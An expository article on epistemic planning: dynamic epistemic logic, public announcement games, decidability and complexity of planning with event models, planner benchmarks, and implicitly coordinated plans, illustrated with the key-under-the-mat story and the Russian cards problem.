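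Common knowledge extends these conditions to the whole grid and lets us encode a harder problem, in which a particular tile must appear infinitely often in the first column. As a result, no program can list all the valid formulas of any of the three logics with common knowledge, so no finite set of axioms and rules proves all the valid formulas of any of them. Undecidability alone would not imply this, since first-order logic is undecidable but has such a proof system. In 2023 it was still unknown whether the versions without common knowledge have one. Balbiani and colleagues had proposed a finite system for their logic, but it turned out to be unsound. An infinitary system, in which one rule needs infinitely many premises, is complete.

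Some changes to the operator make the problem decidable, such as allowing only announcements about basic facts like "The key is under the mat". Van Ditmarsch also reports a more surprising result by James Hales, who allowed *every* kind of informative action, including private messages. Adding this operator does not let the language express anything new, and for each goal φ one can compute an event model that achieves φ whenever any informative action would. The computed model may leave open which of several events takes place, for instance when the goal is that Bob knows whether m is true.

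### When agents prefer to say nothing

Anne and Bob want the same outcome, but people with different goals may have reasons to withhold what they know. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch model this as a *public announcement game* in *What will they say?* (2010). Each agent has a goal formula, and these goals are common knowledge. The agents choose their announcements simultaneously, and each can announce only what she knows to be true. An agent's payoff is 1 if her goal is true afterwards and 0 otherwise.

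In the main example, Ann knows whether A is true and Bill knows whether B is true. It is common knowledge that at least one of A and B is true. Ann is willing for Bill to learn whether A is true only if she also learns whether B is true, and Bill has the same condition in reverse.

```
t: A true, B false  -- Ann --  s: both true  -- Bill --  u: A false, B true
```

Suppose both facts are true. If both agents tell, or neither does, both achieve their goals. If only one tells, that agent fails and the other succeeds. Both telling and both staying silent are therefore *Nash equilibria*, in which neither agent can do better by changing only their own choice.

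However, Ann does not know that this is the game she is playing, because she cannot exclude t, where B is false and so Bill could not announce it. Nash equilibrium is normally used to predict what players will do when they have common knowledge of the game. The agents could have common knowledge of a single combination of announcements that is an equilibrium at every world, but in such an equilibrium nobody says anything informative. Each agent must know her sentence to be true at every world, so announcing it removes no worlds.

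The agents have more options if each chooses a rule for what to announce depending on what she knows, such as "say whether A is true". The payoff is then the average over all the worlds. If both always stay silent, each achieves their goal in two of the three worlds. Ann fails at t, where Bill already knows that A is true and she does not learn about B. Bill fails at u for the corresponding reason. If both always say what they know, both achieve their goals in all three worlds. Both combinations of rules are Nash equilibria, so Ann and Bill may remain silent even though each would do better if both talked.

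An agent cannot cause this if her goal is *positive*, meaning that it involves nobody's ignorance and so stays true after every true announcement. Announcing everything she knows is then at least as good for her as any other announcement, whatever the others say. She knows this even if she doesn't know which world is actual, because she knows the same things in every world she considers possible. In the film example, Anne's goal is not positive, because it requires Bob to stay ignorant if he has not seen the film. She has a best choice in each of the two worlds she considers possible, but the two choices differ.

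## From 2011: announcements as steps in a plan

The operator ⟨!⟩ covers every sentence that anyone could announce, but an agent with a goal usually has only a few possible actions. These may include actions other than announcements, and their order can matter. For instance, Anne can phone Bob, and Bob can take the key and open the door, but he cannot open the door first. *Automated planning*, a branch of artificial intelligence, looks for sequences of actions that reach a goal. In 2011 Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proposed planning with epistemic models and event models, and Benedikt Löwe, Eric Pacuit and Andreas Witzel independently made a similar proposal. Researchers now call this *epistemic planning*.

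### The planning task

Classical planning assumes a single agent who knows all the relevant facts, so a state is the set of basic facts that are true. In Bolander's example of the father and the birthday present, the first state might contain "the father is at home" and "the present is at the post office". The precondition for picking up the present is that the father is where the present is, and the effect is that he has it. If there is only one post office, his plan is to go there, pick up the present, go home and wrap it.

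Epistemic planning keeps this structure but changes what fills it:

| Part | Classical planning | Epistemic planning |
|---|---|---|
| State | the set of true basic facts | an epistemic model with its actual world |
| Action | one precondition and one effect | an event model |
| Transition rule | add the facts that become true, delete those that become false | the product update |
| Goal | a formula about basic facts | a formula that may also concern knowledge |

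A *planning task* consists of an initial state, a finite set of available actions and a goal formula. The father's goal can now include that his daughter does not know he has the present. The task does not list every state he could reach, because there may be too many. With n parcels to fetch, there are at least 2ⁿ states, since each parcel can be at home or at the post office, but the rules for fetching a parcel stay the same. Researchers therefore measure the difficulty of planning against the length of the task's short description.

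The event models of 1998 could not describe Bob taking the key, so epistemic planning adds *postconditions*. An event has a formula for every basic fact p, and p is true after the event exactly when that formula was true before it. If the event does not affect p, the formula is p itself. If someone presses a light switch, the formula for "the light is on" is "the light is not on".

Bob's action of taking the key from under the mat has the precondition m, "the key is under the mat". Its postcondition for m is a contradiction, so m becomes false, and its postcondition for h, "Bob has the key", is a tautology, so h becomes true. The product update changes only in how it sets the basic facts at a new world (w, e), which are now the ones that the postconditions of e produce at w.

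An action is *applicable* in a state if the precondition of its actual event is true at the actual world. A *sequential plan* is a series of actions a₁, ..., aₙ, each of which is applicable in the state that the previous ones produce. It solves the task if the goal φ is true at the end:

s₀ ⊗ a₁ ⊗ ... ⊗ aₙ ⊨ φ

Here s₀ is the initial state, and ⊨ means that the formula on the right is true in the state on the left.

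Suppose that Anne can announce m, Bob can take the key, and Bob can open the door if he has the key. The goal is that the door is open. Starting from (M, w), the three actions in this order are a solution, but so are the last two alone. The key is under the mat at w, so under this definition taking it is applicable even though Bob does not know it is there. A planner looking for the shortest solution would therefore leave out Anne's announcement. Work from 2015 onwards fixed this by recording who performs each action and planning from that agent's point of view.

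### Uncertainty when planning and when acting

A planner who does not know which world is actual can still use this framework if a state may have several *designated worlds*, one for each world the planner cannot rule out. An action is then applicable only if, at each designated world, at least one of its designated events can happen, and the goal must be true at every designated world. *Epistemic Planning* (Baral, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) summarises a tutorial in which Bernhard Nebel expressed several older kinds of planning under uncertainty in this way.

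Suppose there are two post offices and the father does not know which one has the present. Trying to pick it up at the first office has two possible events: he gets it, or nothing happens. Both worlds below are designated before and after this action.

```
before he leaves home:    present at office 1  -- Father --  present at office 2
after he tries office 1:  he has the present                 present at office 2
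```

While planning at home, he does not know which of the two lower worlds he will end up in. They are not linked, because he will see whether he has the present when he gets there. Bolander calls this *plan-time uncertainty*. The link in the first row represents *run-time uncertainty*, which would remain even when he acts.

Earlier planners often fixed in advance which situations an agent can tell apart. This fails if the father tries the first office, finds nothing and goes home. The basic facts are then the same as before he left, but he now knows that the present is at the second office.

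One sequential plan works wherever the present is: go to the first office and try to pick it up, go to the second and try there, then go home and wrap it. In a better plan, he skips the second office if he already has the present. He must know whether a condition holds when he has to choose, so he can't use "if the present is at the first office, go there".

Such branching plans can take the form of a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state. It must assign the same action to states that the agent cannot tell apart, and the agent must know that this action is applicable. The policy solves the task if every possible way of carrying it out reaches the goal.

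The father can also phone an employee of the first office, who knows whether the present is there. His question has three possible events, in which she answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The preconditions are, respectively, that she knows it is there, that she knows it is not, and that she knows neither. Her answer removes the link between the father's two worlds, so he will know where to go before he leaves home. He can plan the call without knowing which answer he will get, as long as he can reach his goal after each possible answer.

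### Plans made only of announcements

If every available action is a public announcement, a computer can always decide whether a plan exists. A truthful announcement either removes at least one world other than the actual one or changes nothing, and announcements that change nothing can be left out of the plan. If the initial model has n worlds, a plan therefore needs at most n − 1 announcements, and a computer could try every sequence up to that length.

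To check a proposed plan, a computer tests whether the first sentence is true, deletes the worlds where it is false, and repeats this for the other sentences before testing the goal. Each test takes polynomial time and the model only gets smaller, so the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber proved in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (2015) that the problem is NP-complete, and so among the hardest in that class, even when the announcements concern only basic facts.

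A small construction shows why finding a plan can be hard. Take a propositional formula that consists of clauses such as "p or not q", all of which must be true. Build a model with an actual world and, for each letter x, two further worlds called "x true" and "x false". One agent cannot tell any of these worlds apart. For each of the further worlds, there is an announcement that removes it and nothing else. The goal has two parts:

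- For each letter, the agent considers at most one of its two worlds possible.
- For each clause, she considers possible at least one world that makes the clause true. For "p or not q", this is "p true" or "q false".

Reaching the goal amounts to choosing truth values that satisfy the formula, and deciding whether such values exist is a standard NP-complete problem. Announcements cannot restore removed worlds, so a planner that makes a bad choice early has to go back and try another.

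*DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such results, uses a number puzzle as an example. Anne has an even number and Bill an odd one, both between 0 and 6, and it is common knowledge that the numbers are consecutive. They may only say whether they know each other's number, and the goal is for both to know. Each world below gives Anne's number and then Bill's, and the actual world is (2, 1).

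```
start:  (0,1) -- Bill -- (2,1) -- Anne -- (2,3) -- Bill -- (4,3) -- Anne -- (4,5) -- Bill -- (6,5)
after Anne says she does not know:
                         (2,1) -- Anne -- (2,3) -- Bill -- (4,3) -- Anne -- (4,5)
after Bill says he knows:
                         (2,1)                                              (4,5)
```

Anne would know Bill's number if she had 0 or 6, so her statement that she doesn't know it removes the worlds at the two ends. Bill has 1, so he now knows that she has 2. When he says that he knows her number, he removes the two middle worlds, and Anne then knows his number too.

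If the numbers only go up to 2, the model has just the worlds (0, 1) and (2, 1), which Bill cannot tell apart. Anne knows his number in both, and he does not know hers in either. Any announcement they can truthfully make is therefore true in both worlds and removes neither, so there is no plan.

If public actions have postconditions, facts can change back and forth, so a plan may need more than n − 1 steps. But the number of worlds still cannot grow, so there are finitely many possible states, and planning remains decidable. With a single world, this is classical planning, which is PSPACE-complete.

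### Actions that agents observe differently

Public announcements cannot achieve some goals. Suppose neither Bob nor Carol knows whether the key is under the mat, and Anne wants both to know that it is without either knowing that the other knows. If she announces it publicly, it becomes common knowledge. Aucher and Bolander (2013), in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, solve a task of this form with two private announcements. Anne tells Bob without Carol noticing, then tells Carol without Bob noticing. Both now know that the key is under the mat, and each thinks the other does not know.

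Private actions can also make a model larger, because the product update may pair one world with several events. In the 2020 survey, Bolander and colleagues describe the coordinated attack with only two actions, sending the messenger from A to B and sending him back. Each action has two possible events, arrival and capture. Postconditions track the messenger's location, so that only the general he is with can send him. Every delivery adds a world to the row, so these two actions generate infinitely many states.

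A planner can try all sequences of actions in order of length. If the goal is Eⁿ d, with n levels of shared knowledge that A means to attack at dawn, it will find a plan with n deliveries. If the goal is C d, it will search forever, because no plan achieves it. Aucher and Bolander proved that no general method can always recognise when no plan exists, even for two agents and actions without postconditions. Bolander and Andersen had already proved in 2011 that planning is undecidable for three agents when actions can change physical facts.

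Aucher and Bolander's proof uses *two-counter machines*, simple computers that store two whole numbers and follow a list of instructions. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, jump to another instruction, or subtract 1 from a counter unless it is zero, in which case the machine jumps. Marvin Minsky had shown that no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever halts. The proof turns each machine into a planning task:

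1. A row of n + 1 worlds represents the number n. Three rows start from the actual world, one for the current instruction and one for each counter.
2. Each instruction has its own actions, whose preconditions test the lengths of the rows. Only the action that matches the machine's next step is applicable.
3. This action changes the rows as the instruction changes the numbers. It lengthens a row by pairing one of its worlds with two events, and shortens a row by having no event that can happen at the last world.
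4. The goal is that the first row has the length that represents the "halt" instruction.

A plan exists exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided whether a plan exists would also decide which machines halt. For two agents whose relations are equivalence relations, the proof replaces each world in a row with a group of three worlds.

Planning for one agent is decidable if she always knows what she does not know, a principle that Hintikka rejected. Every formula about her knowledge is then equivalent to one without nested K operators, so there are only finitely many distinct states. Without this principle, planning is undecidable even for one agent who always knows what she knows.

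Planning with announcements alone is decidable. Joseph Miller and Lawrence Moss proved in 2005 that no algorithm can decide which formulas about repeated announcements are satisfiable. But satisfiability concerns every possible model, however large, whereas a planner is given its initial model.

Aucher and Bolander's result applies to a given model. Let ⟨A*⟩φ mean that some finite sequence of actions from the set A leads to φ. This formula is true in the initial state exactly when the planning task with actions A and goal φ has a solution. If A can contain actions that agents observe differently, no algorithm can evaluate all such formulas, even when the initial model is finite.

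### Where the boundary lies

Researchers then looked for restrictions that make planning decidable while still allowing private actions. One approach limits the use of knowledge operators in pre- and postconditions. The table covers goals that do not involve common knowledge, for any number of agents.

| Preconditions may contain | Postconditions may contain | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|---|
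| basic facts only | no postconditions | PSPACE-complete |
| basic facts only | basic facts only | decidable |
| K without nesting | no postconditions | undecidable |
| K nested up to two deep | no postconditions | undecidable |
| K without nesting | basic facts only | undecidable |
| basic facts only | K without nesting | undecidable |

For the first row, Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber showed in 2015 that a computer needs at most exponential memory. Tristan Charrier, Bastien Maubert and Schwarzentruber reduced this to polynomial memory in 2016. The 2015 results also show that the problem is NP-complete if the events in each action form a chain, as they do in Anne's private announcements. Even checking a proposed plan is PSPACE-hard, by another 2015 result. This contrasts sharply with public announcements, because here the model can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

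The coordinated attack belongs in the second row, so planning can be decidable even when there are infinitely many states. After several steps, a world is a sequence consisting of an initial world and the events that followed. If conditions mention only basic facts, a machine with a fixed amount of memory can read this sequence, track the facts and check whether each event was possible. Such a machine can also compare two sequences to check whether an agent can tell them apart. This gives a finite description of all the states, and a known method can decide whether any state satisfies the goal. The method may take a very long time, since the known upper bound gains another level of exponentiation with each level of nesting in the goal.

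The problems in the last two rows are as hard as planning with no limit on nesting, because an extra action can store whether an agent knows something as a basic fact. Suppose an action has the precondition K_Anne m. The planner can introduce a new fact k and insert an earlier action whose postcondition gives k the truth value of K_Anne m. The original action then only needs the precondition k.

The case in the third row was still open in the 2020 survey. Achilleos (2026) settled it in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, using a puzzle by Emil Post. Each domino in a set has one string of 0s and 1s on its top half and another on its bottom half. The task is to decide whether some of the dominoes, with repeats allowed, can be laid in a row so that the string along the top matches the string along the bottom. No algorithm can do this for every set.

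In the corresponding planning task, two rows of worlds record the top and bottom strings. The first actions add dominoes, and later ones remove the last symbol from both rows. If the two symbols do not match, the plan fails. The goal is to remove both rows entirely. The preconditions only need to refer to worlds one link away, which is enough to recognise the end of a row.

Anne's "I do not know your number" also has a precondition with an unnested K, but the number puzzle is decidable because both players hear everything. Conditions about knowledge cause undecidability only when combined with actions that can make the model grow.

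Burigana and colleagues therefore restrict the states instead of the conditions. They require that if agent i knows that agent j knows φ, then j knows that i knows φ. The state after Anne's e-mail violates this rule, since Bob knows that Anne knows where the key is, but she does not know that he knows it too. The rule limits the size of the states and so makes planning decidable. It suits groups who act and speak in view of one another. A weaker version, which applies only after two rounds of "i knows that j knows", makes planning decidable for two agents but not for three or more.

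### How far planners get

Even when planning is decidable, the models can become too large to handle. *DELPHIC* (Burigana, Felli and Montali 2023) reduces this problem by reusing old worlds instead of copying them. After Anne's whisper to Bob, for example, the product update produces three worlds, two of which are copies of old ones. DELPHIC adds only the new world and points back to the old ones. It does this with Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's *possibilities*, in which each world contains the worlds that each agent considers possible. In one example with five actions, DELPHIC needed 15 possibilities where the standard method produced 126 worlds.

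In one of the test problems, agents walk along a corridor, find boxes in the rooms and tell each other where they are. The goal concerns what they know about the boxes and about each other. With two agents, four initial worlds and 20 actions, the running times were as follows:

| Length of plan | DELPHIC | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 s | 3.6 s |
| 6 | 9.4 s | 25.4 s |
| 7 | 66.3 s | 254.5 s |
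| 8 | over 10 min | over 10 min |

DELPHIC was almost four times as fast for plans with seven steps, but neither method found one with eight. With three agents and 30 actions, DELPHIC found a seven-step plan in 143 seconds, while the standard method ran out of time. In all five versions of this problem, the longest plan DELPHIC found was at most one step longer than the standard method's. The number of action sequences to try grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and storing states more compactly does not reduce it.

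A planner can try fewer sequences if it can estimate how far each state is from the goal. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, trained a neural network to make this estimate. Its input is a graph of the state's worlds and links together with the goal. To produce training data, a planner explored small problems and labelled each state with its distance from the nearest goal state it found. The search then preferred states where the estimated distance plus the number of steps already taken was small.

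They compared this with *breadth-first search*, which tries all shorter plans before longer ones, on 66 problems outside the training data. The averages cover only problems that both methods solved and leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| | With the neural network | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 59 | 61 |
| States explored | 64 | 242 |
| Time | 1.0 s | 0.9 s |
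| Length of plan | 7 | 6 |

The network reduced the number of states explored by almost three quarters, but it saved no time and solved two fewer problems. Briglia and colleagues say it was no faster because their program evaluates states one at a time rather than in batches. A version trained on two kinds of problem solved 64 out of 75 tasks, while the best of four hand-designed estimates solved 62.

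The network did worst on problems where agents pass on secrets to some people and hide them from others, solving 8 of 12 while breadth-first search solved 10. Few plans work in these problems, and states that look alike may need very different plans.

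## 2015 to 2017: plans in which each agent knows its own step will work

In a 2015 workshop paper and its extended 2017 version, Engesser and colleagues set out to exclude plans such as "Bob takes the key and opens the door" when Bob does not know where the key is. In their setting, Anne and Bob share a goal but plan separately and never agree on a plan, so each has to predict what the other will be able to do. Engesser and colleagues call a plan *implicitly coordinated* if every agent in it, when its turn comes, knows that its action is possible and that the rest of the plan will succeed.

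### One action from three points of view

The earlier action "take the key" has the precondition m, "the key is under the mat", so Bob cannot perform it if the key is somewhere else. Engesser and colleagues instead use the action "*try* to take the key", which Bob can always perform.

```
he gets the key              -- Anne --  he finds nothing
precondition: m                          precondition: not m
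effect: h true, m false                  no effect
```

Here h means "Bob has the key". Anne is on holiday and does not see how the attempt turns out, which is why there is a line with her name. Every world satisfies one of the two preconditions, so the action is always applicable.

Suppose that the goal is h and that the story starts in the state (M, w), where the key is under the mat and Bob cannot exclude v. The product update pairs w with "he gets the key" and v with "he finds nothing". No line connects the two new worlds, because Bob can see whether he has the key and Anne could already tell w from v. Whether "Bob tries to take the key" counts as a plan depends on whose uncertainty one starts from:

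| Point of view | Worlds possible before | Worlds possible after | Is h certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An all-seeing observer | w | Bob has the key | yes |
| Anne | w | Bob has the key | yes |
| Bob | w, v | Bob has the key; Bob has nothing | no |

Anne's answer is the misleading one, because Bob has to make the attempt and, as far as he knows, it may fail.

### Perspective shifts and owners

Anne can avoid this mistake by evaluating Bob's action from Bob's position. The *perspective shift* of a state s to agent i, written sⁱ, keeps the same model but designates all the worlds that i cannot tell apart from a designated world of s. A formula φ is true in sⁱ exactly when i knows φ in s, that is, when K_i φ is true in s.

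Perspective shifts can be applied in sequence. To predict what Bob will be able to do, Anne first shifts to her own perspective and then from there to his, which gives (s^Anne)^Bob. In the two-world model this is the same as s^Bob, because Anne knows which world is actual. But (s^Anne)^Bob and s^Bob differ in the model of the e-mail that Bob may or may not have read, whose three worlds are w1 (key there, mail read), w2 (key there, mail unread) and w3 (no key, no mail). The actual world is w1.

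| State | Designated worlds |
|---|---|
| s^Bob | w1 |
| s^Anne | w1, w2 |
| (s^Anne)^Bob | w1, w2, w3 |

Bob has read the mail and knows that the key is there. When Anne plans on his behalf, she still has to allow for the possibility that he thinks there may be no key.

The planning task must also record who performs each action. Engesser and colleagues therefore add an *owner function* ω, which assigns each action a to one agent ω(a). If both Anne and Bob can open the door, the task contains two copies of that action. When an action may involve a certain event, it must also allow every event that its owner cannot tell apart from that one, since she cannot choose between outcomes that look the same to her. Each agent i faces her own version of the task, which starts from her perspective on the initial state.

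### Deriving the condition

Let ((a))φ mean that action a is applicable and that φ is true after it. An ordinary sequential plan a₁, ..., aₙ for the goal γ is one that makes the following formula true in the initial state:

((a₁)) ((a₂)) ... ((aₙ)) γ

Engesser and colleagues look for the formula that should replace this one. They write down two requirements that any reasonable definition should meet, with Y(a₁, ..., aₙ) standing for "a₁, ..., aₙ is an implicitly coordinated plan":

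1. Doing nothing is such a plan exactly when the goal is already true. So Y() = γ.
2. A longer sequence is such a plan exactly when the owner of a₁ knows that a₁ is applicable and that it leads to a state where the remaining actions are again an implicitly coordinated plan. So Y(a₁, ..., aₙ) = K_ω(a₁) ((a₁)) Y(a₂, ..., aₙ).

These leave no freedom in the definition. For two actions, it unfolds as follows:

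```
Y()         =  γ
Y(a₂)       =  K_ω(a₂) ((a₂)) γ
Y(a₁, a₂)   =  K_ω(a₁) ((a₁)) K_ω(a₂) ((a₂)) γ
```

In general, a sequence is an implicitly coordinated plan if and only if this formula is true in the initial state:

K_ω(a₁) ((a₁)) K_ω(a₂) ((a₂)) ... K_ω(aₙ) ((aₙ)) γ

This formula differs from the one for ordinary plans only in the K before each action. In the key story, "try" is Bob's attempt, and K_Anne ((try)) h is true at w. But Bob owns the action, so the definition requires K_Bob ((try)) h, which is false.

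Each K stands in front of a particular action, so the action's owner must know that this particular action will work. Anne lacked this *de re* knowledge when she knew that either revealing the film's ending or keeping quiet would be right, but not which. The condition is stronger than Moses's Knowledge of Preconditions principle, because the owner must also know that her action leads towards the goal.

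A planner can test the formula by working forwards. It shifts to the owner of a₁, applies a₁, does the same for each later action, and checks γ at the end. It can therefore search for plans in the usual way, trying shorter sequences first, with a shift added before each step.

### The plan with the phone call

Now suppose that Anne can announce m. The sequence to test is "Anne announces that the key is under the mat, then Bob tries to take it". Asterisks mark the designated worlds:

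```
start                          w*  -- Bob --  v
shift to Anne                  w*  -- Bob --  v
Anne announces m               w*
shift to Bob                   w*
Bob tries to take the key      Bob has the key*
```

Shifting to Anne's perspective changes nothing, since she considers only w possible. She can make her announcement there because m is true, and it removes v. Shifting to Bob's perspective now adds no worlds, because none is left that he could confuse with w, so his attempt is certain to end with the key in his hand. The formula K_Anne ((announce)) K_Bob ((try)) h is therefore true at w, and the sequence is an implicitly coordinated plan.

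The same calculation works for a plan that begins before Anne has hidden anything. Bolander, Engesser and colleagues (2020), in *Epistemic Planning Tutorial*, let her start with the key in her hand and give her two hiding places, the mat and a flowerbed. Bob does not see which one she uses. With the last step of opening the door, the plan runs as follows:

| Step | Owner | What the owner considers possible before it | What the owner considers possible after it |
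|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the key under the mat | Anne | Anne has the key | key under the mat |
| Tell Bob that it is under the mat | Anne | key under the mat | key under the mat |
| Take the key from under the mat | Bob | key under the mat | Bob has the key |
| Open the door | Bob | Bob has the key | the door is open |

If Anne leaves out the phone call, Bob considers it possible that the key is under the mat or in the flowerbed when his turn comes. He can't take it from under the mat if it is in the flowerbed, so the plan fails at the third step.

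The tutorial also contains a plan without any announcement, in which Bob looks for the key himself. Whether the key is under the mat or in the flowerbed, he will find it and then know where to take it from. Anne can foresee this too, so a phone call is unnecessary if Bob can look.

### What the phone call contributes

Anne tells Bob only a fact, without asking him to take the key or telling him that she has a plan. After the call, "take the key, open the door" is an implicitly coordinated plan from Bob's own perspective, so he would find it if he ran the same search. Anne knows this before she calls, because the formula begins with K_Anne and the claims about Bob's later knowledge fall within its scope. Unlike the speaker in Cohen and Perrault's example, she does not need to make a request, since Bob already wants to get in.

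Agents can also get this information from actions other than speech. If Bob had watched Anne lift the mat and put the key under it, he would have learned the same thing as from the phone call. Engesser and colleagues count this as an advantage of treating messages as ordinary actions in the plan. The planner then works out when a message is needed, and agents do not need a separate round of negotiation first.

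The formula ensures that Bob will *know* that his step is possible and useful, but Bolander and colleagues point out in the tutorial that it does not follow that he *intends* to take it. He might have settled on a different plan that also reaches the goal, a difficulty that led to a new line of work from 2018. The definition also assumes that Bob carries out the search, since agents in these models know every consequence of what they know. Finally, it uses equivalence relations, so neither agent can be mistaken. Pieper, Engesser and Nebel (2025) have begun to extend the definition to agents with beliefs in *Towards Implicit Coordination Planning with Knowledge and Belief*.

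### A text message that may be lost

Suppose that Anne has to send a text message instead, and that the network sometimes loses messages. The action has two possible events:

```
the message arrives   -- Anne --  no message arrives
precondition: m                   always possible
```

Only Bob sees which event happens. Anne cannot tell them apart, so both are designated when she sends the text. The update pairs w with both events and v only with the second:

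```
w, message arrives  -- Anne --  w, no message  -- Bob --  v, no message
```

Bolander's slides for the 2020 tutorial model the generals' messenger in the same way.

The test of "Anne sends the text, then Bob tries to take the key" starts from Anne's perspective, which contains only w. After she sends the text, she considers the first two worlds possible. Shifting to Bob's perspective adds the third, because in the second world he has received nothing and cannot rule out that there is no key. In the third world his attempt fails, so K_Anne ((text)) K_Bob ((try)) h is false at w, and the sequence is not an implicitly coordinated plan.

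The plan may still work. If the message arrives, Bob considers only the first world possible, where K_Bob ((try)) h is true. He takes the key and goes in. All that is missing is Anne's knowledge, beforehand, that he will be able to do so:

| | Phone call | Text that may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bob knows at his turn that trying will work | yes | only if the text arrives |
| Anne knows in advance that Bob will know this | yes | no |

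A reply from Bob would help Anne, even if replies can also get lost. Once she receives it, she knows that he has read her message, so K_Anne K_Bob ((try)) h is true. Bob does not know whether his reply reached her, but he can pick up the key either way. However, Anne cannot include the reply in a plan that is certain to work, because her first text may be lost, and then Bob has nothing to reply to. She can send more, but any fixed number of texts could all be lost.

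### Taking turns and acting together

Anne needs only one reply, whereas no number of replies would be enough for the two generals who have to attack at the same moment. This is because the plan formula contains one K for each action, so a plan with n steps involves at most n levels of knowledge about knowledge. After the phone call, it is common knowledge that the key is under the mat, but the plan uses only the facts that Bob will know this and that Anne knows he will.

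Moses proves a companion result about what agents must know if their actions have to happen in a certain order. Suppose that Anne may leave the key out only if the landlord has agreed, Bob may take the key only after Anne has left it out, and Carol may go in to water the plants only after Bob has taken it. Then:

1. Anne must know that the landlord has agreed, by the Knowledge of Preconditions principle.
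2. Bob acts only after Anne has acted. That Anne knows of the landlord's consent is therefore a necessary condition of Bob's action too, and by the same principle he must know it.
3. Carol acts only after Bob has acted, so she must know that Bob knows that Anne knows that the landlord has agreed.

The theorem assumes that each agent's actions depend only on her information, that agents remember what they have done, and that the condition stays true once it is true. The nesting runs backwards in time in the theorem, from Carol to the landlord, whereas in the plan formula it runs forwards, from Anne to what Bob will know. Both have finitely many levels because the sequence of actions has a first and a last member.

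If Bob and Carol had to act at the same moment, they would need common knowledge, like the generals. According to *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011), ordered responses require at least nested knowledge, and simultaneous responses require at least common knowledge. *The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks* (2013) covers groups that act one after another, with the members of each group acting simultaneously. This requires nested common knowledge, meaning that one group has common knowledge that an earlier group had common knowledge.

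Simultaneous action causes another difficulty for planning. Van Wijk (2015), in *Coalitions in Epistemic Planning*, describes two friends, Annie and Bernadette, who want to spend the evening together, either dancing or at a bar. Annie's phone runs out of power before they decide. It is common knowledge that they will be together if both go dancing or both go to the bar, but neither can tell which the other will choose. Van Wijk therefore counts a joint action as a solution only if it is common knowledge that this joint action, and no other, reaches the goal. She admits that this condition will seldom be met. If Annie could go first and Bernadette could see where she went, Bernadette would know where to go.

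### Letters, and plans that branch

Some plans must depend on information that an agent will receive only while the plan is being carried out. In Engesser and colleagues' example, agent 1 has a letter for agent 3. Agent 1 can pass letters only to agent 2, who can pass them to either of the others. Everyone can see who holds the letter, but only the agent who receives it can see the name on the envelope. Agents 2 and 3 know that the letter is for one of them, but not which one.

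```
start:                   for 2  -- 2, 3 --  for 3 (actual)
after 1 passes it to 2:  for 2  -- 3 --     for 3 (actual)
```

The sequence "1 passes the letter to 2, 2 passes it to 3" is an implicitly coordinated plan for agent 1, who knows that the letter is for 3 and that 2 will read the name and see that passing it on reaches the goal. The same sequence is not a plan for agent 2 or 3 at the start, because as far as they know the letter may be for 2, and then the second step would take it away from the right person. Agent 2 can find her part of the sequence only once she holds the envelope.

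She can plan ahead if her plan covers both cases: "1 passes the letter to me, and I pass it on if it is for 3 and keep it if it is for me." This is a policy like the father's for the two post offices, but with one rule for each agent. As before, an agent must know that her action is applicable, and her rule must assign the same action in all states that she cannot tell apart. It assigns her at most one action in any state, but two agents may both have an action in the same state.

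An *implicitly coordinated policy* must also be finite, cover every state the planning agent considers possible at the start, and continue until the goal is reached. Wherever it assigns an action to an agent, it must cover every result that agent considers possible, including results that an all-seeing observer could rule out.

Engesser and colleagues prove that in any state such a policy can lead to, either the goal is true or at least one agent has an action and can verify the whole remaining policy for herself. Suppose the policy gives agent i an action in a state s, and i cannot tell s from another state t. The policy must give i the same action in t, so it covers every state i considers possible. It also remains finite and still covers all later results, so from i's perspective it is an implicitly coordinated policy for the rest of the task. In the letter example, the agent who can continue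 is agent 1 at the start and agent 2 after the first handover.

This guarantee concerns one policy that everybody follows. Its definition also has a technical weakness, since a policy may treat two states differently even though exactly the same formulas are true in them. Engesser and colleagues left a better definition for later. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann, 2021) introduced a new notion of when an agent cannot tell two states apart.

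### Finding a safe announcement

Engesser and colleagues wrote a planner that finds such plans and policies, and tried it on the Russian cards problem. Alice and Bob each get three of seven cards, numbered 0 to 6, and Eve gets the last one. Alice and Bob want to learn each other's cards, but everything they say is public, and Eve must not learn who holds any card except her own. Other researchers had already shown that particular solutions work, but the planner had to find one from Alice's point of view.

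The initial model has 140 worlds, one for each possible deal. Alice holds 0, 1 and 2, so she can narrow these down to the four worlds where she has that hand. To keep the search manageable, the experiment fixed the form of the conversation. Alice first names five hands, one of which is hers, and Bob then says which card Eve has. Alice chooses her four false hands from the other 34 of the 35 possible hands, which gives her 46,376 possible announcements, and Bob has seven, one for each card.

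The planner took about two hours and 600 MB of memory. In its solution, Alice announces that her hand is one of 012, 034, 156, 236 and 245.

Bob can always work out which listed hand is Alice's. Her hand must come from the four cards he does not hold. Any two listed hands share at most one card, so together they contain at least five different cards and cannot both come from those four.

Eve holds only one card, so she can rule out fewer hands:

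| Eve's card | Hands she can rule out | Hands that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 034, 236 | 012, 156, 245 |
| 4 | 034, 245 | 012, 156, 236 |
| 5 | 156, 245 | 012, 034, 236 |
| 6 | 156, 236 | 012, 034, 245 |

In each row, every card other than Eve's own is in at least one of the remaining hands and missing from at least one. If Eve holds 3, for example, she cannot tell whether Alice has card 0, because 012 contains it and 156 does not. Eve learns nothing new from Bob's reply, "Eve has card 3", because she already knew her own card and knew that Bob would be able to name it. But Alice learns from the reply that Bob has 4, 5 and 6.

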